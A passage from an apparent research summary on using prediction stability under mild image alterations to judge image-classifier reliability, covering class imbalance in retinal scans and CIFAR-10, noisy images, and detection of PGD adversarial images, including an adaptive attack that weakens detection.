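Part of the gap between consistency and accuracy arose because class frequencies differed between the training and test sets. Only 8% of the training scans showed drusen, deposits under the retina, but the four classes were equally common in the test set. The model recognised just 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong predictions on them were as stable as its other predictions. Adjusting the models' outputs for the different class frequencies closed about 40% of the gap.

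Kalita and Singh reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs from the training data. The resulting model recognised only 9% of the birds and cats in the test set, but its predictions on them survived 82% of the alterations. Like the constant model, though to a lesser degree, it kept labelling them as more common classes.

### When confidence is misleading

Stability tests are most useful when something has made the model's confidence unreliable. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, the models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points. The consistency score separated right from wrong predictions better than the margin did, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.11 higher. The slight blur was the most informative alteration, probably because it removes some of the noise. If the prediction changes when the noise is reduced, the noise may have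 caused the original prediction.

The advantage appeared only under noise, and on blurred images the consistency score did worse than the margin. Combining stability with confidence in a predictor helped under noise only if the predictor's training data included labelled examples of similar noise.

Images that an attacker has already altered are another exception. Kalita and Singh attacked 14 networks with PGD and then applied the six mild alterations to the attacked images. PGD often makes a network very confident in the wrong class, but mild alterations can still change that prediction. At a budget of 2/255, the consistency score distinguished clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence scored 0.37, which is worse than chance, because the networks tended to be more confident on the attacked images. At 8/255, the AUROC was 0.73 for consistency and 0.02 for confidence.

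An attacker who knows about the test can try to pass it. In a further experiment on four networks, the attack raised the loss on the true label while keeping the new prediction stable under the six alterations. With a strong emphasis on stability and a budget of 4/255, the AUROC for detecting attacked images fell to 0.09, but the attack changed only 6% of predictions, compared with 98% without that emphasis. Most of the images that escaped detection were therefore failed attacks, which did not change the prediction but made it more stable. A moderate emphasis was more dangerous because the attack still changed 70% of predictions, while the AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.67. Kalita and Singh tried only one form of this attack, with 20 steps, and do not claim that the test would withstand a stronger one.
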